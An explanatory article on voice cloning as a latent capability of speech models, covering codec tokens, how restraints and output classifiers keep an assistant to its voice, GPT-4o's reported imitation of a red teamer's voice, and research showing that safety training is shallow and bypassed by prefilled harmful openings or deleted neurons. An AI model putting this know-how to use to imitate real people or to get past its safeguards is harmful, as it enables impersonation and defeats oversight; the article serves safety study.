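# Voice cloning and other latent capabilities that harmless changes can release in multimodal models

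## How a speech model learns to copy voices, and what holds it to one

A speech language model is a neural network that takes in sound and produces speech, much as a text language model takes in and produces writing. Many voice assistants now run on these models. Some of the models are multimodal, meaning that one network handles text, sound and sometimes images. Developers build speech language models in two broad steps. In pretraining, the network learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of recordings by many speakers. In post-training, the developer shapes the network into an assistant that answers questions, declines some requests and speaks in an approved voice.

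Pretraining can give a model latent capabilities, which are abilities that the finished assistant does not normally show. One example is zero-shot voice cloning, which means speaking in the voice of someone the model was never trained on, using only a sample in its context (the sound and text it has received so far). A restraint is whatever keeps a latent capability from showing. Voice cloning is convenient for studying how well restraints work, because an assistant receives a sample of someone's voice in every spoken conversation, and a listener can often hear when it answers in the wrong voice.

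### From sound to tokens

A digital audio recording at 24 kHz contains 24,000 numbers per second, each of which can take 65,536 values when stored as a 16-bit integer. A model that predicted them one at a time would have to produce a very long sequence for even a short sentence. *Neural audio codecs*, an explainer from the French research laboratory Kyutai, describes the usual solution, a pair of networks called a neural codec. An encoder turns the waveform into a much shorter sequence of discrete codes, and a decoder turns the codes back into sound. These codes are called audio tokens, and a model can learn to predict them as it would predict words.

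Codecs of this family mostly get their tokens by residual vector quantization. The encoder summarises each short slice of sound, called a frame, as a vector (a list of numbers). The first codebook holds a fixed set of reference vectors, and the codec records the index of the nearest one. A second codebook encodes the remaining error, a third encodes the error left after that, and so on. For example, suppose the value to encode is the single number 7.3 instead of a vector. If the first codebook contains 0, 5 and 10, the codec picks 5, which leaves an error of 2.3. If the second contains −2, 0 and 2, it picks 2, which leaves 0.3. If the third contains −0.25, 0 and 0.25, it picks 0.25, so the encoded value is 5 + 2 + 0.25 = 7.25.

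In *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used EnCodec, a codec that reduces each second of sound from 24,000 samples to 75 frames of eight tokens. Each token comes from a codebook of 1,024 entries. Ten seconds of sound becomes a grid of 750 by 8 tokens. The early codebooks recover broad properties like the speaker's identity, and the later ones add fine detail.

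A codec learns by reconstructing the whole sound, so its training doesn't require it to separate the words from the speaker's voice. *What Makes Codec Tokens Effective for Target Speaker Extraction?* (2026) still describes codec tokens as generally mixing linguistic content, speaker characteristics, prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech) and acoustic detail in one representation, although some newer codecs separate them. Researchers call such mixed tokens acoustic tokens, in contrast to semantic tokens, which come from clustering the internal features of a speech-understanding network and carry mostly the words.

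### Why the next token keeps the voice

AudioLM, a Google system from 2022, was an early demonstration of what follows from treating sound this way. Borsos, Marinier and colleagues (2022), in *AudioLM*, trained it on 60,000 hours of English speech without transcripts or other annotation. The objective is the same as for text models. For a sequence of tokens h₁, h₂, …, h_T, the network learns to maximise

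p(h₁, …, h_T) = ∏ₜ p(hₜ | h₁, …, hₜ₋₁),

that is, to give each actual token a high probability in view of all the tokens before it.

No term in that formula refers to a speaker, so the model learns to keep to one voice from its training data. The recordings were audiobooks, in which the tokens at second four nearly always carry the same voice, microphone and room as the tokens at second three. A network that spread its predictions over every voice in the corpus would put most of its probability on wrong tokens, and training would correct this. The easiest way to predict well is to extract the voice from the preceding sound and continue in it. The model does the same with any recording it is given at generation time, so three seconds of a stranger's speech make the stranger's voice the most probable continuation.

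Borsos and colleagues checked this with speakers from outside the training set. AudioLM first continues the semantic tokens and then generates acoustic tokens to match, so they could test which tokens carry the voice. They gave it three-second prompts, had it generate seven more seconds, and ran a 291-speaker classifier on only the new part. The classifier picked the prompt's speaker in 92.6% of cases. When AudioLM had only a recording's semantic tokens and had to generate the acoustic ones itself, the figure fell to 3.2%, compared with 0.3% for chance. A model they trained on acoustic tokens alone preserved the voice and the recording conditions, but its words were often close to babble. Continuing a voice is evidently easier to learn than producing coherent language, and does not depend on it.

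The classifier chooses the likeliest of 291 known voices, so the 92.6% figure shows whose voice a continuation most resembles but little about how closely. A listening test gives some evidence of closeness. Ten raters heard ten-second clips, knew that the first three seconds were real, and judged whether the remaining seven were. They were right 51.2% of the time, which is statistically no better than guessing.

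### Measuring how alike two voices are

Later work mostly relies on a graded measure, speaker similarity. A speaker-verification network, trained to decide whether two clips come from the same person, converts each clip into an embedding: a vector arranged so that clips of one person point in roughly the same direction. Speaker similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors,

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

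where a · b multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. It runs from −1 to 1, and higher means more alike. With two-number embeddings a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the product is 12 + 12 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. With c = (4, −3) the product is 12 − 12 = 0, so a and c have a similarity of 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but the calculation is the same.

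The measure can also describe failures over time. In voice drift, a model's similarity to its starting voice declines gradually, while in a voice switch it drops suddenly because the model has changed to another voice, such as the user's.

Wang and colleagues used the measure to evaluate VALL-E, Microsoft's 2023 text-to-speech system. Given a text converted to speech sounds and a three-second recording of a voice, VALL-E generates speech of the text in that voice. They trained it on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks by about 7,000 speakers. Earlier systems had used at most about 600 hours. They tested VALL-E on speakers who were not in its training data.

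| Speech compared with a clip of the target speaker | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|
| Another real recording of the same speaker | 0.754 |
| VALL-E with a three-second prompt | 0.580 |
| YourTTS, the best earlier zero-shot system | 0.337 |
| VALL-E, first stage run without the voice sample | 0.236 |
| GSLM, which works from semantic tokens | 0.126 |

The fourth row comes from a separate experiment in which the intact system scored 0.585. Removing the sample from the stage that generates the first codebook's tokens reduced the similarity by more than half, even though the later stage still had the sample. The voice depends heavily on the context, and the first codebook's tokens determine most of it.

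Although VALL-E's similarity score was only 0.58, human listeners rated its likeness to the speaker at 4.38 on a five-point scale, close to the 4.5 they gave genuine recordings of the same person. On VCTK, a test set with more varied accents, pairs of genuine recordings of the same speaker scored only 0.546 with three-second samples, and VALL-E scored 0.382. A similarity score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score for genuine pairs, on the same recordings and with the same verification network. VALL-E's score on VCTK rose to 0.484 with ten-second samples, so a longer sample gives the model more of the voice to copy.

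Wang and colleagues trained the first stage with ordinary next-token prediction, without marking any part of a recording as the voice sample. They point out that any earlier stretch of a recording then serves as a prompt for what follows. For a model trained this way, a user's question is as much a prompt as a voice sample supplied on purpose.

VALL-E also copies more than the voice. Given a sample with reverberation, it produced speech with reverberation, while YourTTS produced clean speech. Given an angry sample, it produced angry-sounding speech, though it had no training on labelled emotions. Wang and colleagues support both findings with example recordings but no scores, so it is unclear how regularly they occur. Both fit the mechanism, because room acoustics and emotion persist through a recording just as the speaker's voice does, and next-token training rewards continuing all three.

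### Voice conversion that nobody trained

AudioLM and VALL-E were built to continue and copy speech. *MiMo-Audio* (2025), a report by the LLM-Core team of the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a general-purpose model that learned a harder form of copying without a training task for it. This was voice conversion, which renders one person's utterance in another person's voice with the same words. The team pretrained a seven-billion-parameter model on more than 100 million hours of speech, over 1,600 times as much as AudioLM had. In the stage where the model learned to produce speech, it trained on seven formats, none of which was voice conversion: speech to continue, mixed speech and text, speech recognition, reading text aloud, reading aloud in a described style, audio captioning, and plain text.

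To test whether the model could copy a voice from examples, the team put 16 pairs of clips into the context. In each pair, speakers A and B said the same sentence. The model was then given a new sentence by A and had to produce it in B's voice. Early in training, it could barely do this. After about 0.7 trillion tokens its performance rose steeply, at about the same point as its performance on spoken general-knowledge questions, and later levelled off. For related abilities, such as changing the emotion or speaking rate of a clip, the team provides only demonstration recordings.

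A model can learn voice conversion without training on it because other tasks teach the skills it needs. Continuing speech teaches the model to keep the same voice, and reading aloud teaches it to speak given words. Voice conversion needs both. This is awkward for developers because the list of training tasks is a poor guide to what the model can do.

The Xiaomi team credits scale, and also a tokenizer (the component that turns sound into tokens) that preserves as much of the signal as possible. To compare tokenizers, the team encoded and decoded English recordings, then measured speaker similarity to the original. Its own tokenizer scored 0.85, and Mimi, Kyutai's codec, scored 0.74. The tokenizer of GLM-4-Voice, another speech model, scored 0.12, because its tokens encode the words and little else. A model that receives only such tokens has little of the user's voice to copy. It also gets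 less of the tone and feeling in the user's speech, and conveying these is much of the reason for building speech-to-speech models.

### One stream or two

One of two common ways to lay out a conversation for a speech model is as a single stream, where the user's tokens come first and the assistant's reply follows in the same sequence. MiMo-Audio does this, with speech and text interleaved. When the reply begins, the most recent voice in the context is the user's, and the only thing that favours a different voice is what the model has learned about changes of speaker.

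Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024), in *Moshi*, used separate streams for the model's audio and the user's. Moshi is Kyutai's full-duplex model, which listens and speaks at the same time. Its codec, Mimi, produces a frame of eight tokens every 80 milliseconds. The first token carries mainly linguistic content and the other seven carry acoustic detail. At every frame Moshi models 17 parallel sequences: one of text transcribing its own speech, eight of audio for its own voice, and eight of audio for the user. A large network condenses everything up to that moment into a single vector, and a small one uses it to predict the new frame's tokens in order, text first. In live use the system keeps the predictions for its own nine sequences and discards those for the user, because the microphone supplies the user's actual audio.

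Moshi gives the assistant's voice its own channel, but the network doesn't have a separate set of abilities for each side of the conversation. Its audio pretraining used seven million hours of recordings with all speakers mixed into one stream. Kyutai then used software to pick out one speaker per recording and put the rest on a second stream, and later trained the model on 2,000 hours of telephone calls with each party on a separate channel. In the last stage, the model trained on more than 20,000 hours of synthetic dialogue in which Moshi always had the same actor's voice and the user's voice varied at random.

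The training loss, however, covers all 17 sequences in every multi-stream stage, including the user's. So the stage that settles the assistant's voice also continues to reward the network for predicting strangers' voices on the user's channel. The network regularly uses its ability to produce other voices during this stage, and has to learn which channel they belong on.

### Where a restraint can sit

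Developers can put a restraint in the pretraining data, in post-training, in the prompt, or in a check on the output.

Filtering training data can keep a model from learning an ability in the first place. Défossez and colleagues used it on a related problem, the exact reproduction of training recordings, including voice and background melody. When they prompted a model trained on the raw data with the first three seconds of the most frequently repeated audio segment, it reproduced the segment almost every time. After they removed frequent duplicates from the data, they found no exact copies in 100,000 generations. Voice copying in general is harder to filter out because it comes from the variety of speakers in the data, and a model trained without that variety would probably also understand fewer people. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety document for a multimodal model with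 a voice mode, says that data filtering alone cannot deal with harms that depend on context. Voice copying is one example, since the model is supposed to imitate the actor hired to provide its voice but not the user.

Post-training changes what the model tends to do. OpenAI used recordings in its selected voices as the ideal responses for GPT-4o to learn from. Kyutai used a single actor for the same purpose, recording monologues in more than 70 speaking styles, and the results of its own voice consistency test strongly supported the method. MiMo-Audio's developers instead drew the assistant's voices in their training dialogues from a large library. They list breaks in timbre, the characteristic colour of a voice, during dialogue as one of the finished model's limitations, but the report does not establish whether the library caused them.

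A developer can also restrain the model through its context, using a voice prompt, which is a short recording that sets the voice the model speaks in. *PersonaPlex* (2026) describes this for a model built on Moshi's architecture. Before the conversation starts, the developer places a speech sample on the assistant's audio channel and leaves the text channel empty, then supplies a written description of the assistant's role while the audio channel stays silent. A steady 440 Hz tone fills the user's channel throughout. The assistant then speaks in the voice of the sample. GPT-4o's system message likewise contains a voice sample. The model keeps to the approved voice by cloning it from the context, so the developer cannot remove the ability to clone voices without also losing the restraint.

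An output check inspects what the model produces without changing the model. OpenAI runs a separate classifier on GPT-4o's audio as the model generates it, and blocks the output if the speaker does not match the chosen preset voice. A simple check of this type could compare each new stretch of audio with a reference clip and stop the conversation when speaker similarity falls below a threshold. But in the VALL-E figures, genuine pairs averaged 0.754 on one set of recordings and 0.546 on another, so a threshold that suits the first could reject much legitimate speech in the second.

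Unlearning means changing a trained model to remove a given ability or piece of knowledge. Here it would remove the ability to speak in other voices, which the developer doesn't try to do in any of the last three cases. If it succeeds, the developer no longer needs to restrain the model from using other voices.

### Benign shifts and attacks

Elicitation means getting a model to show a capability, on purpose or by accident. A benign shift is a change in input, setting or weights that nobody made to defeat the restraint. Street noise behind a caller's voice is a benign shift in input. An hour-long conversation is a benign shift in setting if testers stopped at five minutes. A company makes a benign shift in the weights when it fine-tunes a model on its own customer-service dialogues or compresses it to fit a smaller computer. In an attack, someone makes the change because it might break the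 restraint.

A benign shift differs from an attack in its purpose, which the sound itself may not reveal. A burst of noise from a passing lorry is a benign shift, but the same noise is part of an attack if someone chose it for its effect on the model. A user who asks the assistant to imitate them out of curiosity is harmless, but the request still falls outside the definition of a benign shift because it deliberately seeks the behaviour that the restraint prevents. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o similarly separates adversarial uses, such as impersonation for fraud, from voice generation in non-adversarial situations. The second category includes rare cases in testing where the model unintentionally imitated the user.

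Some benign shifts are easy to foresee, and developers train for them. In Moshi's last training stage, Kyutai varied the loudness of the user's channel in half of the examples and added background noise in 30%. It also simulated room reverberation and mixed in faint, delayed copies of Moshi's own speech, to mimic a microphone that picks up the loudspeaker. The stated purpose was general robustness rather than protecting the voice in particular.

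Attacks and benign shifts also require different evidence. Someone testing against attacks looks for the worst possible input, and a single success shows that the restraint can fail. For benign shifts, testers need to measure how often it fails under ordinary conditions, which is hard when the rate is low. If a model changed voice in one conversation out of 100,000, a test of 1,000 conversations would most likely miss it, but a service with a million conversations a day would have about ten cases daily.

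## The recorded cases of models using a voice they were not given

The best-documented voice switch comes from OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI devotes only one sentence of the system card's PDF to the rare instances when the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. The web version adds a recording of one instance. According to OpenAI's caption, the model bursts out with "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice similar to that of the red teamer, who was testing the model for failures on OpenAI's behalf.

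Laptop Mag's *I was excited for this new ChatGPT feature* describes the assistant starting its answer in a male voice and changing to another partway through. Such an abrupt change is a voice switch, not voice drift. The evidence that the new voice resembles the tester's comes from listeners, who can compare it with the tester's speech at the start of the clip. OpenAI published no speaker similarity score for the two voices.

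It is also unclear how finished the model was, because OpenAI does not state which phase of testing produced the clip. More than 100 outside red teamers tried successive versions of GPT-4o between early March and late June 2024. In the first phase, ten of them had single exchanges with a model still in development. In the last, 65 people held real-time conversations with release candidates through the iPhone app. A very early version might have had little training to keep to one voice. However, the card describes unintentional voice generation, in the present tense, as a remaining weakness of the model, so post-training had evidently not removed the behaviour by the time OpenAI published it.

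### What OpenAI wrote about noise

OpenAI gives no cause for the voice switches in the PDF dated 8 August 2024 or in the copy it posted that October, though many accounts of the incident blame background noise. OpenAI does discuss noise in the PDF's list of known limitations, but as a problem for safety in general, without mentioning the model's voice. It cites "anecdotal evidence" that poor-quality audio, background noise and echoes made the model's safety behaviour less robust, and that interruptions during the model's replies had a similar effect.

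In the web version, OpenAI adds a footnote to the sentence about rare instances, saying it has correlated some of them with short, often inaudible messages from the user. Users often produce these messages when they are somewhere noisy, such as when using the assistant hands-free while driving, or when they cough. OpenAI adds that spoken conversations take more turns than typed ones, and that spoken turns are more often cut short or malformed.

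This claim is narrower than saying that noise caused the behavior. It covers only some instances, all of which involved a short, barely audible message. A cough in a quiet room can produce one, as can traffic. Neither the footnote nor the caption links the published clip to such a message.

OpenAI also gives no figures for the correlation, so its strength is hard to judge. Suppose, hypothetically, that 60% of voice switches followed a short, inaudible message. Such messages would be twelve times as common before a switch as in general if they made up 5% of all user turns, but there would be no correlation if they made up 60%.

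OpenAI's later post *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026) says that Advanced Voice Mode, the ChatGPT feature that ran on GPT-4o, relied on silence to detect when the user had finished and could mistake background noise for the end of a turn. Noise could therefore produce a malformed turn by cutting a message short, as well as by masking it. OpenAI does not connect this to voice switches.

If the correlation holds, these are benign shifts, and any widely used voice product will meet them constantly.

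The date the footnote first appeared is uncertain. Its absence from the PDF does not mean that OpenAI withdrew the claim, because the PDF and the web page differ in other places too. For example, the score for avoiding unsafe content in spoken replies is 0.93 in the PDF and 1.0 on the web page. Indirect evidence also suggests that the explanation was public early on. Windows Central's *OpenAI's GPT-4o model emulates the user's voice in a noisy background*, written when only selected subscribers had the voice mode, attributes the explanation to OpenAI.

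### What reporters inferred

Other coverage from the time varies on whether background noise caused the imitation. The Decoder's *GPT-4o's unexpected party trick* gives no cause and treats noise as a separate weakness, as the PDF does. heise online's *ChatGPT imitated the user's voice during internal OpenAI tests* notes that OpenAI gave no reason for the switch in the clip, then reports that the technology site Ars Technica suspected background sounds had acted like an accidental prompt injection, meaning input that overrides the developer's instructions. DailyAI's *GPT-4o system card highlights weird voice assistant risks* makes the link more firmly, describing the outburst as apparently related to noise in the input.

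TechRadar's *It's not an echo* omits the hedge and reports that the system card found that a noisy input triggered the imitation. The footnote supports a weaker version of this claim for some of the instances, but the claim remains a guess for the clip.

Windows Central also reported that the problem no longer affected the model, citing an OpenAI spokesman who told the news site TechCrunch that the company had added a "system-level mitigation". But that is a safeguard around the model. It can stop users from hearing the wrong voice without making the model less likely to produce it, which is consistent with the card's description of a weakness that "still exists".

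### More than a prompt

Another common simplification is that only a prompt kept GPT-4o to its voice. TechRadar attributes the voice to a hidden system prompt containing an authorised sample, which "is not foolproof", and presents the output classifier as a later addition by OpenAI. The system card describes a more thorough arrangement, but does not date the classifier.

OpenAI states that in all of its post-training audio data, the ideal response used the voice sample in the system message as its base voice. It also trained the model with a diverse set of user voices, so that the model's behaviour would not depend on who was speaking. The model was thus repeatedly trained to answer in the system message's voice after hearing a different one from the user.

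The third safeguard is the output classifier. When it detects the wrong voice, the system blocks the reply and ends the conversation. The classifier caught every meaningful deviation in OpenAI's internal evaluations. Those evaluations included clips in which the model had responded in a voice from the prompt, so OpenAI evidently had several examples of this.

A switch to the user's voice therefore means that both the sample and the training failed to keep the model in its assigned voice. It is unknown whether the classifier was running when the tester made the recording. If it was, it did not act in time to block the copied speech heard in the clip.

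### How rare "rare" is

OpenAI did not publish a rate for the voice switches, the number of instances, or the number of conversations in which they occurred. Even a count from red teaming would be hard to apply to ordinary use, since red teamers spend their time on unusual inputs.

Most of OpenAI's other audio tests could not have supplied the figure either. To reuse its existing text tests, the company converted the questions into speech with Voice Engine, its text-to-speech system, and played them to GPT-4o. It scored only the text of the replies, except in tests specifically about the voice. OpenAI notes that a transcript does not show whether a reply was in an unexpected voice. It also notes that the synthetic questions may not represent conditions such as background noise and cross-talk.

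In one of these tests, OpenAI kept the assistant's voice fixed and varied the user's voice across 27 samples from English speakers from many countries. It found no difference in how consistently the model followed its safety rules. That is reassuring about the content of the answers, but the test would have counted a correct answer as a success even if the model had spoken it in the user's voice.

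Public complaints are not much help in estimating how often models switch voice. If the classifier works as OpenAI describes, a user whose assistant changes voice will mostly notice that the conversation has ended. False alarms have the same effect, and OpenAI acknowledges that they may cut off more conversations than necessary when people speak languages other than English. So a lack of public recordings would be compatible with a model that switches voice fairly often behind an effective check. All Things How relays a claim from a user on X that the imitation had happened, but such claims are weak evidence without a recording and some way to confirm where it came from.

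### Stray sounds in 2025

On 7 June 2025, OpenAI updated Advanced Voice Mode for paying users to make its intonation, pauses and emphasis more natural. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for that date list two known problems. The first is an occasional loss of audio quality, including unexpected variations in tone and pitch, which is more noticeable with some of the preset voices. The second is rare "hallucinations", OpenAI's term for unintended sounds that resemble advertisements, gibberish or background music. The notes describe these hallucinations as persisting, so they predate the update.

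OpenAI's entry is strong evidence that the problems existed, because the company is describing faults in its own product, but it is weak evidence of voice switches. It does not mention users' voices. Tone and pitch can vary while a voice remains recognisably the same, so the first problem could be voice drift or merely odd delivery, and OpenAI gives no measurements that would settle it. (Xiaomi's acknowledgement that timbre can break during dialogue with MiMo-Audio is similarly hard to classify.) Something that resembles an advertisement might well include an announcer's voice, but OpenAI doesn't specify this. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's voice is now more natural* mentions only one user who reported an advertisement in the middle of a conversation, at a time when OpenAI did not serve any.

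The background music is more informative about restraints in general. A model can learn to produce music from pretraining recordings that contain it, but a voice assistant has no reason to play any during an ordinary answer. By August 2024, OpenAI had built filters to detect and block music in the model's output, partly to keep it from reproducing copyrighted material, and had instructed the model not to sing during the limited first release. Ten months later, some users were still hearing sounds like background music. Either the filters missed them or OpenAI was no longer running the filters in the same form. In both cases, a latent capability appeared unprompted in a finished product, and the output checks did not always stop it.

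### GPT-Live in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI made GPT-Live, a full-duplex model, the default for voice conversations in ChatGPT. OpenAI says GPT-Live focuses on the user's voice better than its predecessor did amid traffic or nearby conversations. It also says the model uses predefined voices and has safeguards to prevent it from imitating a real person's voice.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes a first round of red teaming on a model with no safety training, followed by two more rounds as the company improved the safeguards. The red teamers worked without system-level mitigations, so an output check could not hide a failure, and they tested impersonation and disturbances in the audio, among other things. OpenAI concluded from the early findings that voice cloning and impersonation were already "policy-compliant by default", and concentrated on other problems, such as sexual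 content and emotional reliance.

That sounds like a clear improvement on GPT-4o, but it is hard to tell how large, because the card gives no figures for voice cloning and does not describe the prompts. Red teamers who test for impersonation usually ask the model to imitate someone, and a model can decline every request and still switch voices after a cough. The version without safety training may also have already learned to keep to its preset voices, if OpenAI counts that as part of building the product.

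OpenAI now has better material for measuring accidental switches. Some of its new tests replace synthetic questions with recordings from users who agreed to share them, and these can contain the noise and half-finished messages that the GPT-4o footnote describes. But the scores OpenAI published from these tests cover disallowed content, not whether the model kept its voice.

Outsiders may also find future reports easier to check. Since 31 July 2026, supported audio from GPT-Live has carried a SynthID watermark, a hidden signal that identifies it as machine-generated, and OpenAI offers a public tool that detects it. If someone posts a recording of ChatGPT speaking in the wrong voice, the watermark could help show whether the model produced the speech, as long as the signal is still detectable in the recording.

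## The view that the restraint is a thin layer over an intact ability

GPT-4o sometimes copied a user's voice even though every spoken answer in its post-training data used the assigned voice. One explanation is that post-training mostly changes which abilities a model uses and leaves the abilities almost untouched. On this view, the restraint is a small addition to a network that can still copy voices as well as before, so a small disturbance may bypass it.

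GPT-4o's ability to copy voices must be intact, because the model gets its approved voice by copying a sample. It is less clear that the restraint is thin. The evidence for that comes from text models, in which researchers can suppress a known ability and then test how much of it remains.

### A wrapper of a few neurons

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used tasks so simple that they knew exactly what the model had learned. They pretrained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on strings of letters from an artificial grammar, teaching it, among other tasks, to count how often a given letter occurred. In one version, the letter to count was "a" in 99.9% of the counting examples. They then fine-tuned the model to count "b" instead, with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment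 to the weights) 10 or 100 times lower than in pretraining.

Jain and colleagues also gave each string in some of the fine-tuning data exactly one more "b" than "a", so a model could get the right answer by counting the a's as before and adding one. The model that had rarely been trained to count b's did well only on strings with this pattern, which suggests that it used the shortcut. They call the small added step a wrapper.

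If the wrapper explanation is right, the network should still contain the old counter. Deleting just 5 to 15 neurons from models fine-tuned at the lower rate let them count a's again and made them worse at counting b's. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity, could also still recover the number of a's.

Jain and colleagues then retrained the models on the original task to measure how quickly the old ability returned. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, models that had practised counting both letters in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps. The model with the wrapper took about 3,000. A comparison model that had to learn to count a's from a different starting point needed 4,500 steps and the higher learning rate. The hidden ability therefore returned sooner than a new one could be learned, but the wrapper model needed only about a third fewer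 steps than the comparison model, which is less striking evidence than the deleted neurons.

Jain and colleagues made a cleaner comparison using short English stories. They pretrained models to write stories with requested features, such as a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them to avoid twists. One fine-tuning method cut the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as for a control model pretrained without twists. The researchers then trained both models to write twists.

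| Training steps on twists | Twists suppressed by fine-tuning | No twists in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The two models' outputs looked the same at the start, but one model still had most of what it needed to write twists.

### How long a hidden ability lasts

Fine-tuning that at first only hides an ability can eventually destroy it if it continues. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on an artificial grammar with several interchangeable forms for each symbol, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of the forms. The models soon stopped producing the missing forms but could still interpret them in their context. This ability lasted for orders of magnitude more training steps before it decayed.

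Luo and colleagues explain the gap by how the weights move. Fine-tuning pushes steadily against the unwanted output, so with learning rate η the relevant weights move a distance proportional to ηt in t steps. The unused representations get no steady push and are moved only by random differences between batches of training data, and a random walk covers a distance proportional to η√t. To cover a fixed distance d, the steady push needs about d/η steps and the random walk about (d/η)². With a learning rate ten times lower, suppression takes ten times as many steps and erosion takes a hundred times as many. Their measurements at three learning rates fit this pattern. Fine-tuning at a low learning rate therefore leaves an especially long period in which the ability is hidden but intact.

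The effect was less pronounced in real language. Luo and colleagues trained an eight-layer model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model had stopped writing French well before step 100, and its internal grasp of French began to decline after about step 100. They found a similar separation only in limited cases in programming models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

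This kind of decay affects abilities that the fine-tuning no longer exercises. Moshi's last training stage still rewards it for predicting users' voices, and GPT-4o copies a voice sample in every conversation, so there is little reason to expect voice copying to fade in either model.

### Why the first few tokens matter most

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked at where in a reply post-training makes a difference. They took 330 harmful requests and paired each with a harmful answer. At each position in the answer, they gave the request and the answer so far to both a finished chat model and the pretrained model it came from, and compared the two models' predictions for the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

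D(P‖Q) = Σᵥ P(v) ln(P(v)/Q(v)),

where P(v) and Q(v) are the probabilities that the chat model and the pretrained model give to token v. It is zero when the predictions are identical. With only two possible tokens, predictions of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have a divergence of about 1.76, while (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4) have one of about 0.02.

Qi and colleagues compared the predictions of Llama-2 and Gemma chat models with those of models that had no safety training. In both cases, the predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens of a harmful answer but were much alike after that. They call this pattern shallow alignment.

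Whether a model refuses depends largely on the first few words of its reply. The Llama chat model began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its pretrained version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but when Qi and colleagues started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The pretrained model could already continue a refusal, so safety training only had to make it start one.

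A reply that starts harmfully tends to continue harmfully. The chat model almost never gave a harmful answer when it wrote the whole reply itself. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and with 40 tokens, in 57.0%. A model can make a harmful answer very unlikely by making its first token unlikely, even if every later token remains as likely as before.

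*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why training produces this pattern. In ordinary next-token training, the gradient on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02, then 1 − p is 0.98. For a later word with a probability of 0.95, it is only 0.05, so training changes the later predictions little.

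The formal proof assumes that later tokens become almost certain. In the two Llama models tested, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but settled around 0.5, which the paper describes as high for open-ended text. At that probability, training still pushes on later tokens with half its maximum strength. The theory therefore explains why training favours early tokens, but not why it would leave later ones unchanged.

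The same reasoning plausibly applies to speech, since AudioLM and VALL-E continue in the voice of the audio they are given. Post-training might mainly determine the voice at the start of a reply and leave the rest to continuation, in which case a reply that began in the user's voice would tend to stay in it. But the studies behind this reasoning did not test speech models. In the clip OpenAI published, the voice changed partway through the answer, according to Laptop Mag. Continuation could explain why the new voice persisted, but not why the voice changed.

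### Training can make the restraint deeper

Whether alignment is shallow depends on how developers train a model. Qi and colleagues further fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 256 harmful requests, with replies that often began as a harmful answer and then turned into a refusal. This training reduced how often the model continued a five-token harmful start from 42.1% of cases to 2.8%, and a 40-token start from 57.0% to 4.5%. Its score on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The equivalent for speech would be training examples in which a reply starts in the wrong voice and then switches to the approved one.

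Two later studies produced deeper changes by other means. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as standard training did. Between positions 20 and 100 of a reply, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses a conversation before it answers. Training affected the whole assessment, with the largest effect near the decision, well after the first tokens.

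Some newer models also resist a bad start written for them better than the 2023 and 2024 models that Qi and colleagues tested. The UK's AI Security Institute reports that when testers write the start of a frontier model's reply, the model often drifts back towards its usual behaviour. When asked whether it had written the start, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 correctly said no for 9–35% of those that conflicted with its preferences, with no false alarms.

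A model may also continue a harmful reply even though its internal state marks the reply as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that this signal strengthened as the reply went on, but it was clear only when the researchers inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn. The information needed for a correction was therefore still present well into the reply, although the model did not normally use it.

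### How a rare failure becomes common

A simple calculation shows how a model can start to fail often without learning anything new. It is an illustration and does not describe any real product. Suppose that each reply comes out in either the approved voice or one wrong voice. Let m be the log-odds margin in favour of the approved voice, which is the natural logarithm of its probability divided by that of the wrong voice. Then

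P(wrong voice) = 1/(1 + eᵐ).

With m = 7, eᵐ is about 1,097 and the wrong voice appears in about 0.09% of replies. If noise or some other benign shift lowers m to 4, eᵐ is about 55 and the wrong voice appears in about 1.8% of replies. Lowering the margin by 3 always multiplies the odds of the wrong voice by e³, or about 20, but the effect on its probability depends on the starting margin.

| Margin before the shift | Wrong voice before | Wrong voice after m falls by 3 |
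|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.09% |
| 7 | 0.09% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 27% |
| 1 | 27% | 88% |

The model is equally good at producing the wrong voice in every row, and only the balance between the voices changes. With a margin of 7, a tester who sampled 1,000 replies would have about a 40% chance of seeing no failures, and might conclude that the model could not copy voices. With a margin of 4, the tester would see about 18 failures.

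A few difficult conversations can also produce many of the failures. If 95% of replies have a margin of 7 and the other 5% have a margin of 4, that 5% accounts for about half of the failures. This would create the kind of correlation that OpenAI reported between voice switches and short, inaudible messages, even if the model handled nearly all such messages correctly.

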